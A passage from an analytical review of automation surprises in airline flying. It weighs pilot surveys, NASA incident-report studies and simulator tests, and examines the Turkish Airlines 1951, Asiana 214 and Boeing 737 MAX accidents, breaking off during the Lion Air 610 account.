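Fifty-five per cent of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, and only 13 per cent during cruise. Trippe and Mauro suggest that this is because traffic is heavier near an airport, controllers give more instructions, and crews have to reprogram the automation while preparing to land. They also suggest that a crew's earlier error may have no effect until the descent. Equipment problems were more likely than flight-path deviations to appear in cruise, which makes sense if equipment problems depend on hours of operation.

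This is evidence that surprises depend on the complexity of both an aircraft's software and its surroundings, since the software is the same in cruise as on approach. It isn't conclusive, because crews may be more likely to report a deviation near airports, where controllers watch aircraft closely.

Trippe and Mauro could trace what had set off 213 of the surprises, and in 140 cases, or 66 per cent, it was something a pilot did. Something external had prompted the pilot's action in 72 per cent of those 140 cases, so they cannot all simply be put down to pilot error. In 73 of these prompted cases the pilot was trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in most of the others the pilot was dealing with an equipment problem. Pilots set off about 39 surprises, or 18 per cent of the traceable ones, without any such prompt.

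The autoflight system or another aircraft system appeared to have caused a further 24 per cent of the traceable cases. Trippe and Mauro had to rely on the pilots' accounts to identify these causes. Pilots who suspected a fault often wrote that they had contacted maintenance, but rarely said what the mechanics had found.

They concluded that no single remedy would be enough. They recommended training that lets pilots predict what each mode will do, displays that show the path the automation will fly, and arrival procedures with fewer unnecessary changes. Reducing those changes would address the instructions behind about a third of the traceable surprises without modifying aircraft or retraining pilots.

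In the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how crews recovered from a surprise, 45 per cent went back to flying by hand and the other 55 per cent used some level of automation.

### Three surprises a year

Incident reports can't show how often pilots are surprised, because crews don't report every surprise and nobody counts the flights without one. Sarter and Woods had also warned that such reports cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. De Boer and Hurts therefore surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flying for *Automation surprise* (2017). They recruited the pilots through the pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, and asked them about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

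Pilots averaged about three surprises a year. About 10 per cent of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, in which the aircraft's position, speed or configuration reduced the margin of safety. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft. Many surprises were trivial. For example, one pilot programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft turned back towards the start. The pilot knew why this happened, but wrote that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

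The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or 336 a year if they took no long breaks. The survey's averages then imply:

| | Surprises | Undesired aircraft states |
|---|---|---|
| Per pilot per year | 3 | 0.3 |
| Flights between events | about 110 | about 1,100 |
| Over a 30-year career | 90 | 9 |
| Per year at an airline with 1,000 pilots | 3,000 | 300 |

The last row counts pilots' experiences, and two pilots may report the same event, so the number of separate events could be as low as half the count. De Boer and Hurts estimate that every one to three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Even an event that a pilot meets only once every three years happens regularly across an airline.

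These figures rely on pilots' memories. Pilots probably forget many minor surprises, in which case the true rate is higher than three a year and the share with an undesired state is lower than 10 per cent. Volunteers may also have had more surprises than other pilots. The survey also missed cases in which the pilot never noticed the automation's unexpected behaviour.

Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and in duty periods of more than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts concluded that surprises reflect the complexity of systems and interfaces "rather than cognitive errors". The finding about modes supports the role of complexity, but ruling out cognitive errors is harder to defend, because long duty periods make pilots tired without making the aircraft more complex.

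### Complacency or sensemaking?

De Boer and Dekker used the same questionnaire to compare two explanations of why surprises happen.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. In the model they built from these experiments, people who see a machine work well pay it less attention, and they become more careless over time because nothing appears to go wrong. The review found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention, although the word suggests laziness.

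The alternative is a sensemaking account by Rankin, Woltjer and Field. In this account, people overlook or explain away signs that don't fit their picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they have to find a new picture.

Both accounts can explain the missed level-off. On the complacency account, the MD-88 captain had seen many successful level-offs and no longer checked that capture was armed. On the sensemaking account, the captain assumed that capture was armed and interpreted everything during the climb accordingly. When the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain abandoned that assumption and immediately formed another, "it didn't arm", which was also wrong. The choice matters because the accounts suggest different remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey wanted to make users more resistant to complacency and bias, while de Boer and Dekker wanted designers and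 trainers to deal with the complexity of the situations pilots face.

De Boer and Dekker derived three contrasting predictions and compared them with the pilots' answers:

- If complacency is to blame, a surprise should damage trust in the automation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported no change in trust, and only 9 per cent reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale.
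- A complacent pilot should need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. In fact, 89 per cent said they had noticed it themselves, 7 per cent credited an alerting system and 5 per cent the other pilot.
- Pilots should name too much trust or poor awareness of the situation as causes more often than a lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker found the reverse.

They concluded that all three results supported sensemaking. Each has weaknesses.

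The trust result fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's model, but the model predicts only that a single bad experience "may" reduce trust considerably. Under the sensemaking account, trust will not necessarily fall. Almost any result would be compatible with that, so passing this test gives the account little support. De Boer and Dekker also report statistical tests, but these show only that the pilots didn't spread their answers evenly over the available options, and neither account predicted an even spread.

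### Who notices first

The wording of the questionnaire probably influenced the second result. Pilots asked to recall exclaiming "What is it doing now?" will tend to recall a time when they noticed something odd. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may also prefer to remember solving the problem themselves, but consider this explanation far-fetched.

None of the Dutch pilots said that air traffic control had discovered the surprise, but in Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, controllers noticed before the pilots or at the same time in 20 per cent of cases. For aircraft that had strayed off course, the figure was 69 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the controller noticed first.

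Part of the difference comes from what each source collects. Most of the Dutch surprises didn't put the aircraft anywhere it shouldn't have been, so a controller had nothing to notice. Crews writing to NASA more often described a deviation. But surprises that lead to a deviation matter most for safety, and in many of them the crew misunderstood the situation until someone else corrected them. A controller can do this because radar shows where the aircraft is, regardless of what the crew believes the automation is doing.

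Who notices first is weak evidence that a crew was complacent, because a crew stuck with a mistaken picture of the situation would also need outside help.

### What the pilots named as causes

The third result depends on whether one counts events or causes. The 180 pilots could each name several causes, and they named 315 in total. De Boer and Dekker report "system malfunction" as 63 per cent of the 180 events, but they report too much trust, which pilots named 38 times, as 12 per cent of the 315 causes. As a share of events, too much trust is 21 per cent.

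The table puts the main causes on the same basis, assuming that the published percentages for wrong manual input and lack of knowledge are shares of events. This is very likely, because otherwise these five causes would leave almost none of the 315 reasons for the other options.

| Cause named by pilots | Number of events | Share of 180 events | Share of 315 reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 63% | 36% |
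| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 24% | 14% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 38 | 21% | 12% |
| Lack of system knowledge | about 34 | 19% | 11% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 25 | 14% | 8% |

On either basis, pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which counts against de Boer and Dekker's argument. But on a second question, about surprises in general, lack of knowledge averaged slightly higher than too much trust (3.1 compared with 2.9 on a six-point scale).

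Their case therefore depends heavily on reading the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings. That reading is plausible, because technical systems appeared to set off only 24 per cent of the traceable surprises in Trippe and Mauro's reports, whereas pilots named a malfunction in 63 per cent of the Dutch events. But 24 per cent is still a substantial share, and the Dutch survey had no maintenance records to separate real faults from imagined ones.

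De Boer and Dekker also treat the pilots' answers inconsistently. They overrule pilots who blame a malfunction but accept what pilots say about their own complacency, which people are unlikely to see clearly in themselves. They acknowledge that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust a machine and how poorly they monitor it.

The eye-tracking experiment supports De Boer and Dekker's view better than their own survey does. Nine pilots looked at the mode that would stop the aircraft descending and did nothing, so telling them to monitor more carefully probably would not have been enough. But seven others apparently hadn't looked, and the complacency account explains their behaviour at least as well. De Boer and Dekker concede that Parasuraman and Manzey's model can also account for people who look without seeing, as a special case of biased attention. The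 two explanations overlap, and pilots on a busy approach have less time both to check the automation and to work out what they are seeing.

### Startle and surprise of every kind

A much larger study of NASA's reports, Sharma and Ganuthula's *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (2026), covers startle and surprise in general, so it doesn't show how common automation surprises are. Sharma and Ganuthula searched 38,655 reports from January 2012 to March 2022 for words such as "startled", "surprised", "panic", "froze" and "overwhelmed", and found 2,642 reports that contained them, or 6.8 per cent. Two researchers read a sample of 150 of these, and about 83 per cent of the sample clearly described startle or surprise.

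The search terms described a pilot's reaction, whatever its cause. The search would therefore include a pilot frightened by turbulence but miss one who calmly described an aircraft failing to level off, unless the account contained one of the terms. For this reason, the 6.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often automation surprises occur. It also does not conflict with Trippe and Mauro's 234 surprises in 558 reports, because they had already selected reports that mentioned automation.

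The two studies also seem to disagree about when surprises happen, but both findings can be true if crews file more reports about approaches. Sharma and Ganuthula calculated the share of reports from each phase of flight that involved startle or surprise, and found it fairly constant, at 5.9 to 8.2 per cent, with no marked peak on approach. Trippe and Mauro calculated what share of all their surprises occurred in each phase.

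Reports with these words were more likely to mention fatigue, high workload and physiological problems. They mentioned the human-machine interface only slightly more often (10.5 per cent compared with 9.2 per cent), and after adjustment for the other factors this difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against interface design as a cause of automation surprises, because most of the events may have had nothing to do with automation. The link with workload is partly built into the method, since a pilot who writes "overwhelmed" is often describing a high workload.

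Pilots lost control of the aircraft in 7.1 per cent of the startle and surprise reports, compared with 3.0 per cent of the others. The study can't show whether the reaction caused the loss of control or resulted from it. Some airlines already teach pilots a method for managing startle and surprise. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 pilots who use one in service, and they felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. Such a method may help a crew recover, but they can use it only after noticing that something is wrong.

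## Five puzzles put to airline pilots: understanding falls as complexity rises

Mauro and colleagues tested what pilots know, separately from their attention and workload. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of five events in which a properly working autoflight system did something its pilot hadn't expected, and asked them to explain each event. Although the pilots weren't flying while they answered, the share whose explanations were all acceptable fell from 83 per cent for the easiest event to 21 per cent for the hardest.

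### The five events

One event involves the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. A controller tells the pilot to turn sharply towards the beam. The pilot sets the heading and arms the localizer mode, but the aircraft flies through the beam and turns back to capture it from the other side. The aircraft is going too fast, at too wide an angle and too close to the transmitter, to complete the turn at a standard angle of bank, and a pilot flying by hand would overshoot too.

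Another puzzle takes place on a short runway with a hill ahead. The pilot selects a heading ten degrees to one side, takes off, engages the autopilot and presses the heading button, but the aircraft keeps climbing straight ahead. The autopilot won't turn away from the runway's direction until the aircraft reaches a certain height. In most aircraft the display doesn't show this height, and the crew can't change it. A pilot flying by hand could have turned immediately.

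In the runway event, a controller changes the landing runway as the aircraft leaves its cruise route for the approach. The pilot enters the new runway correctly, but the aircraft holds its heading and never joins the new approach. Each approach in the flight management computer is tied to a particular runway, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the flight plan. When the computer can't close the gap, it keeps the aircraft on the last valid heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, there is no gap, so the same entry works on some flights and fails on others.

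In the vertical navigation event, the pilot programs a descent correctly, but the aircraft fails to cross certain points at the required altitudes. The computer uses the aircraft's height, ground speed and distance from each point to work out whether those altitudes are achievable, but it doesn't always warn the crew when they aren't.

The altitude event resembles the MD-88 captain's missed level-off. An aircraft is climbing, and the display shows that the autopilot has begun to capture the selected altitude. A controller then assigns a new altitude below the aircraft. The pilot dials it in, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. Mauro and colleagues explain that the autopilot, once in capture mode, was no longer responding to new inputs.

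That can't be the whole explanation, because an autopilot that ignored the new altitude would have levelled off at the old one. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) describes the same test in simulators. The Boeing 757, 767 and 777 did level off at the old altitude. The Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 switched to vertical speed mode and held their current rate of climb or descent, which took them away from the new altitude, as in the puzzle. The right answer depends on the type of aircraft, and the flight manuals didn't describe this behaviour.

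### What the pilots understood

Of the 202 pilots who filled in the questionnaire, 24 gave answers too unclear or incomplete to use. The other 178 all answered the take-off question, and half of them answered each of the remaining four. Pilots could give as many explanations as they liked. The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if it didn't say how the cause had produced the behaviour.

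| Event | Pilots | All explanations acceptable | At least one acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | 89 | 83% | 91% |
| Altitude capture | 89 | 49% | 58% |
| Turn after take-off | 178 | 48% | 68% |
| Runway change | 89 | 29% | 42% |
| Vertical navigation | 89 | 21% | 39% |

Mauro and colleagues give the range as 19 to 86 per cent in their abstract, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots. Nineteen pilots gave only acceptable explanations of the vertical navigation event, and 86 did so for the take-off event.

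The captains in the sample had flown 10,854 hours on average and the first officers 2,418. Rank, hours, years of flying and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict who would do well. Pilots with more experience of automated aircraft did slightly worse, although that could be chance. Wiener had similarly found that more than half of the Boeing 757 pilots in his study said the automation still surprised them after a year on the aircraft, according to figures that Vakil and Hansman reproduce.

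A likely reason is that pilots mostly encounter the same common situations. Vakil and Hansman suggest that pilots simplify their mental models around what they see most often, leaving out rare modes and conditions. A pilot could then fly thousands of uneventful hours and become more confident in a rule without seeing its exceptions.

Pilots who considered the flight management system predictable gave better explanations. Pilots who considered it complex also gave better explanations on the vertical navigation question. The study can't show whether the pilots' views of the system or their understanding of it came first, but it makes sense that both views went with better explanations, since someone who understands such a system would know that it follows rules and that there are many of them.

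### Why complexity leads to surprises

Mauro and colleagues concluded that understanding fell as the automation became more complex. One reason is that modes interact. Vakil and Hansman's diagrams list four vertical modes for the Boeing 727 of 1964 and sixteen vertical and speed modes for the 757 of 1983. Four modes allow 12 changes from one to another, and sixteen allow 240. Many of these never happen, but a pilot has to know which can and what triggers them.

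According to Woods and Sarter, features accumulate without an overall plan as manufacturers make local improvements and try to satisfy different customers. Airlines then teach pilots a "basic" set of modes, which varies by airline, and leave them to learn the rest on the job.

Another of Vakil and Hansman's simulator tests shows how much small details can matter. An aircraft was descending from 33,000 feet to a selected altitude of 29,000. As it passed 31,000, the knob that sets this altitude was turned to 35,000, quickly in some runs and slowly in others. The speed matters because a new altitude takes effect only after the knob has been still for a moment, about two seconds on the 737. The aircraft was either in vertical speed mode or in flight level change, a mode that takes it to the selected altitude at a set airspeed.

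| Aircraft and mode | Knob turned quickly | About one click a second | Knob turned slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737, vertical speed | Keeps descending | Starts to level off, then keeps descending | Levels off near 31,000 ft |
| 757/767, vertical speed | Keeps descending | Levels off a few hundred feet lower | Levels off near 31,000 ft |
| A320, vertical speed | Keeps descending | Keeps descending | Keeps descending |
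| 737, flight level change | Climbs at once | Starts to level off, then keeps descending | Levels off near 31,000 ft |
| 757/767, flight level change | Pauses, then climbs | Levels off a few hundred feet lower | Levels off near 31,000 ft |
| A320, equivalent mode | Changes mode and keeps descending | Changes mode and keeps descending | Changes mode and keeps descending |

A 737 pilot who had learned in flight level change mode that selecting a higher altitude makes the aircraft climb would be wrong to expect the same in vertical speed mode. In several of these cases the aircraft was also descending away from the selected altitude, so nothing would have made it level off before it reached the ground.

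Hidden data also make the automation hard to understand. In the runway and vertical navigation events, the outcome depends on stored routes and calculations that the crew can't see. This makes it hard for pilots to learn from experience, because an entry can work one day and fail the next without their seeing what was different.

The difference may also lie outside the aircraft, in the wind or the timing of a controller's call. Some invented numbers show how quickly the possibilities grow. Suppose an autoflight system has ten vertical modes and six lateral ones, which can occur in any combination. Suppose also that its behaviour depends on five outside conditions, such as wind and distance from the airport, and that each can take three values:

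- Mode combinations: 10 × 6 = 60
- Combinations of outside conditions: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243
- Situations in total: 60 × 243 = 14,580

Practising every situation once, at five minutes each, would take 1,215 hours, or about 61 years for a pilot who spent 20 hours a year in the simulator. Two more vertical modes would add 2,916 situations, but one more outside condition would add 29,160. A system can therefore become much harder to predict even if its software stays the same, because people start using it in more varied surroundings.

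The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because pilots don't need to practise every situation if one rule covers thousands of them. A thermostat works in every kind of weather, but its users need to know only that it heats the room when the temperature is too low. A system is hard to learn when it has many separate rules and exceptions, and exceptions are more likely to turn up the more situations it has to handle.

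Mauro and colleagues therefore want pilots to learn how each mode works as well as the procedures for using it. For each mode, a pilot should know what it controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. A pilot who knew the last of these would have known what to expect in the altitude event. But training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time even for the existing material and often had to teach recipes.

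*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that skills memorised in training don't carry over well when a familiar problem occurs without warning. In one of their own experiments, the researchers gave crews in an Airbus A330 simulator an overheating engine, a lightning strike and a storm approaching the airport. After the lightning strike, the automatic throttle worked in some modes but not in others, a fault the researchers had invented and no manual described.

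### The escalation principle

Complexity does the most harm when people have the least time to deal with it. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle is that people have to process more information as a problem gets worse or events speed up.

*How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) illustrates this with a space shuttle launch in which a leak that was easy to recognise made work for more and more people. A few minutes into the ascent, a flight controller noticed that a power unit was losing hydraulic fluid. The controllers quickly calculated that the leak was too slow to require abandoning the ascent. They then had to inform the flight director and the rest of the team, and work out a new order for shutting down the power units that would help them diagnose the leak. They later met engineers to discuss what the leak meant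 for re-entry and for a planned docking with the Mir space station.

Mission control could call in specialists, whereas an airliner usually has two pilots. If a controller changes the runway late, the pilots have to reprogram the computer and check the result while slowing down, descending and answering the radio. Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones.

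The principle comes from watching people handle incidents, and Woods and Patterson don't measure how steeply the demands rise. The shuttle team coped well, so a rising workload doesn't always lead to a surprise, but it does leave less time to notice and correct a wrong expectation. Woods and Patterson add that people often cope by abandoning the systems that get in their way, which hides the problem from designers.

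### Is complexity really the cause?

Mauro and colleagues used only five events, and they ranked them by complexity only when discussing the results. They put the localizer event at the bottom, the take-off and altitude events in the middle, and the two events involving the flight management computer at the top. Even if they had set these levels beforehand, the results would have had a one in 30 chance of matching them by luck. A ranking made afterwards is weaker evidence, but this one isn't arbitrary, because the two computer events do depend on more data and calculation.

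The events also differ in other ways. Pilots know the localizer problem from flying by hand, but the take-off and altitude events have no manual equivalent. The more complex events also involve more hidden data. Comparing the localizer and vertical navigation events helps a little to separate these two explanations. In both, the aircraft may be unable to reach its target from where it is, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. Yet 83 per cent of pilots explained the localizer event and 21 per cent explained the vertical navigation event, so the lack of a manual equivalent can't account for the whole pattern, and hidden calculations are a better candidate.

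The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. The localizer question mentioned a "sharp turn", which almost reveals the answer. The vertical navigation question stated only that the pilot had programmed the descent properly and that the aircraft had missed its restrictions. A fairer test would give pilots equally detailed descriptions and vary the complexity and the hidden data separately.

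Vakil and Hansman did have a measure of complexity that didn't depend on their own judgement of each case. They used cyclomatic complexity, a measure from software engineering that counts the independent paths through a program. For a mode change, it is the sum of the numbers of conditions, either-or branches and possible end states. Switching from programmed lateral navigation to a selected heading takes one button press and has one result, so it scores 2. On the MD-11, going from altitude capture back to vertical speed, as the MD-88 captain did by accident, scores 10.

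In an online survey that drew 93 responses, Vakil and Hansman asked pilots to name the mode changes they found most complicated. The 29 changes they could analyse had an average complexity score of 6.45, compared with 3.91 for 33 typical changes on the 737 and 757. The gap remained when they compared changes on the same aircraft. This supports the link between complexity and difficulty, but only roughly. When pilots rated how much harder their chosen changes were than two simple ones, the ratings didn't rise with the scores. Vakil and Hansman suspect this is because they calculated the scores from manuals, and pilots' mental models differ from the manuals. The survey also didn't measure how often the changes surprised pilots.

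A system that does more needn't be harder to understand. *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) distinguishes functional complexity (roughly, how much a system does) from conceptual complexity (roughly, how much its user has to understand). It proposes building interfaces on what pilots already know. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, argue that the number of action sequences pilots have to memorise is what matters. The localizer result fits both views, because the automation there has the same limits as a pilot and behaves much as a pilot would.

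Each generation of airliners generally had fewer accidents than the one before, even as modes multiplied, according to Boeing figures for 1988 to 1997 that Vakil and Hansman reproduce. Other things improved over the same period, so this doesn't show that surprises became rarer. Accidents tended to peak soon after a new generation entered service and then fall. Vakil and Hansman think operators discovered the problems early and dealt with them through training and new procedures. If so, aviation has managed complexity partly by finding surprises in service, sometimes through accidents.

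### Can better feedback make up for complexity?

Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers could make the automation much simpler, because it has to fly in a complex environment with little help from pilots. Woods and Sarter offer an alternative to simplifying it: "increasing complexity can be balanced with improved feedback."

Vakil and Hansman tested this with a side-view display of the aircraft's predicted path and upcoming mode changes. Airline pilots watched simulated flights and spoke up when they saw a problem. With the display, they realised sooner that the aircraft would miss an altitude restriction, which is what goes wrong in the vertical navigation puzzle. They also understood mode problems better, although that result was statistically significant only at the 90 per cent level, rather than the usual 95. The pilots were volunteers and may have been keen on new technology.

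The predicted path assumed that the automation would keep doing what it was doing. A display like this can show that an aircraft is about to fly past its target altitude, but it can't show what a controller will ask for next, or how the autopilot would respond to an input the pilot hasn't made. For that, the pilot still needs a good mental model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro therefore treats poor mental models and poor information about the automation as separate causes that need separate remedies.

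Feedback also has to reach people when they can use it. Woods and Patterson describe diagnostic systems from early artificial intelligence research that explained their conclusions only after reaching them. By then the operators were busy with the fault and its consequences, and checking the explanation against their other displays added to their work, so they ended up ignoring the systems. Adding an alarm for each known surprise would cause similar trouble. Woods and Sarter therefore want displays that people can take in at a glance and that show what is about to change.

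Better displays don't necessarily reach the cockpit, either. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, found that several redesigned interfaces had reduced pilots' confusion, but the newest airliners had changed little. The reasons were economic. Manufacturers wanted pilots to move between models without a new licence qualification, and a redesign would have added training costs and made certification harder to predict. Mumaw proposed adding a separate display that shows what the autoflight system is doing and will do next, without changing the rest of the cockpit.

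## Three airliner accidents: Turkish Airlines 1951, Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most surprises that pilots describe do no harm. Turkish Airlines 1951, Asiana 214 and two Boeing 737 MAX flights were exceptions, with 358 deaths in total. In each case, official investigators reconstructed what the automation was doing and what the crew knew about it.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying the plane as part of training, with the captain as instructor. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

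The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, while the automatic throttle used the left one. The throttle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one signalled a fault. The left altimeter was reading minus 8 feet but signalled no fault, so the autopilot and the automatic throttle were working from different heights.

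Just before touchdown, the automatic throttle normally enters a mode called "retard flare" and reduces the engines to idle. It does this when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are far enough out and the autopilot isn't holding a selected altitude. The false reading met the height condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. The crew then met the other two conditions by extending the flaps and selecting vertical speed mode to begin their descent. The automatic throttle closed the thrust levers as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

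The pilots expected idle thrust at that point. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway so late that they were about 170 feet above the glide path, the radio beam that marks the correct descent. They had to descend steeply to reach it while slowing down for landing.

| Time | Event | Height and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 to 10:24:23 | Crew selects vertical speed; "RETARD" appears and thrust goes to idle | 2,000 ft, about 170 knots |
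| 10:24:36 | Third pilot remarks that a radio altimeter has failed; captain agrees | Descending |
| 10:24:46 | Aircraft reaches the glide path | 1,300 ft, 169 knots |
| 10:25:10 | Crew sets the flaps for landing | 900 ft, 158 knots |
| 10:25:23 | Speed drops below the selected 144 knots | 750 ft |
| About 10:25:38 | Box around the speed reading turns amber and flashes | 126 knots |
| 10:25:47 | Stall warning | 460 ft, about 107 knots |
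| 10:25:56 | Crew pushes the thrust levers fully forward | About 350 ft, already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | Recording ends | |

The Dutch Safety Board thought the thrust and speed would have looked normal for about the first 75 seconds. After that, the automatic throttle should have added power to hold 144 knots, but the levers stayed where they were. The pilots would have had to notice that something had failed to change, which people find very hard. Meanwhile the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose, which slowed it further.

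"RETARD" appeared at the top of both pilots' screens, where the throttle's speed mode would normally have been, but neither pilot mentioned it. The false height also set off a landing-gear warning several times during the descent, kept the left autopilot from engaging, and removed the guidance bars from the captain's display. When the crew armed the speed brakes, a green light confirmed that they were armed, while an amber light indicated that they should not be.

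None of these signs pointed to the throttle. The pilots identified the faulty altimeter about 15 to 25 seconds after the throttle had acted on its reading, but had no way of knowing that the two were connected. Boeing's documentation for pilots implied that only the right altimeter mattered when the right autopilot was flying. A warning not to use the automatic throttle for an approach with a failed altimeter appeared only in guides for preparing a flight, which a crew would consult if the altimeter had failed before departure. The board called the result "an automation surprise that cannot be traced in the Boeing 737 books".

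The pilots discovered their low speed when the control columns began to shake, 15 seconds before the recording ended. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the automatic throttle three seconds after the shaking began, but nobody selected full power for another six seconds. According to the board, the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had applied full power and lowered the nose at once.

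### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain flying for the first time as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), found that the pilot flying had switched off automatic speed control without meaning to. It happened in four steps:

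1. A controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They didn't descend quickly enough, and reached that point well above the glide path.
2. To get down faster, the pilot selected flight level change. But the crew had already set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb towards it.
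3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle to stop the climb. In flight level change, overriding the levers puts the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD.
4. The pilot lowered the nose and continued the approach. In HOLD, the automatic throttle remains on but leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, so the engines stayed at idle as the aircraft slowed down.

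Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on how the crew had operated the aircraft, said Boeing added HOLD to give pilots more control and flexibility. On older Boeings, pilots had to disconnect the automatic throttle before they could briefly adjust the thrust. HOLD was an exception to the rule that the automatic throttle worked full time, so a pilot who had learned only that rule would expect the throttle to control the speed in HOLD too.

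The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which shows guidance bars on the display. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice on visual approaches of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at once, the automatic throttle would have gone into speed mode and held 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but the crew turned them off at different times. The aircraft's protection against flying too slowly thus depended on the timing of two switches that have no obvious connection with the engines.

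The NTSB's summary gives heights but not times for the last part of the approach. The times in the right-hand column below are estimates that assume the plane kept descending at 1,200 feet a minute, its rate at 500 feet. The real times would have been longer if the descent slowed.

| Height above the airport | What happened | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | Speed passes through 137 knots, still falling; engines at idle | 25 seconds |
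| About 200 ft | Crew realises that the aircraft is too low and too slow | 10 seconds |
| Below 100 ft | Crew begins to abandon the landing | Under 5 seconds |

At 500 feet, a pilot who glanced at the airspeed would have seen exactly the right value. Only its downward trend and the idle engines showed that it would soon be too low. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft could no longer do so.

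The NTSB found that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle share control of speed in flight level change mode, and what happens when a pilot overrides the thrust levers. It listed the complexity of these systems as a contributing factor, along with poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It called for a simpler design and better training. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, which gave them little practice in flying by hand.

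The pilots also got little help from each other. Asiana's procedures required the pilot flying to call out the switch to flight level change mode, but he apparently didn't, and the monitoring pilot was probably busy with the flaps. The designers had intended the aircraft's low-speed warning for cruise, where a crew has far more height in which to recover.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the automatic throttle to maintain it. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem with the throttle.

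### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Lion Air pilots had never heard of the automated function that contributed to the two 737 MAX accidents. Boeing added this function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

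Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, described how MCAS worked in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX); PK-LQP* (2019). The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side, without checking it against the other. The computers normally alternated between flights, so a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS on one flight but not the next.

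Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Its designers had assumed that pilots would fully cancel each movement with the switches. If pilots cancelled only part of a movement, the next one would add to what was left.

In earlier 737s, pilots could stop the stabiliser from moving nose down by pulling back on the control column. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. An accurate mental model of the older 737 was therefore wrong for the MAX, and neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS.

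### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor's readings were wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew stopped it by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, and flew on to Jakarta. They reported some of the faults, but not that they had cut the power or that the stall warning had been active.

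A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The times below run from the start of the stall warning. The stabiliser settings are in units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim and zero is the limit.

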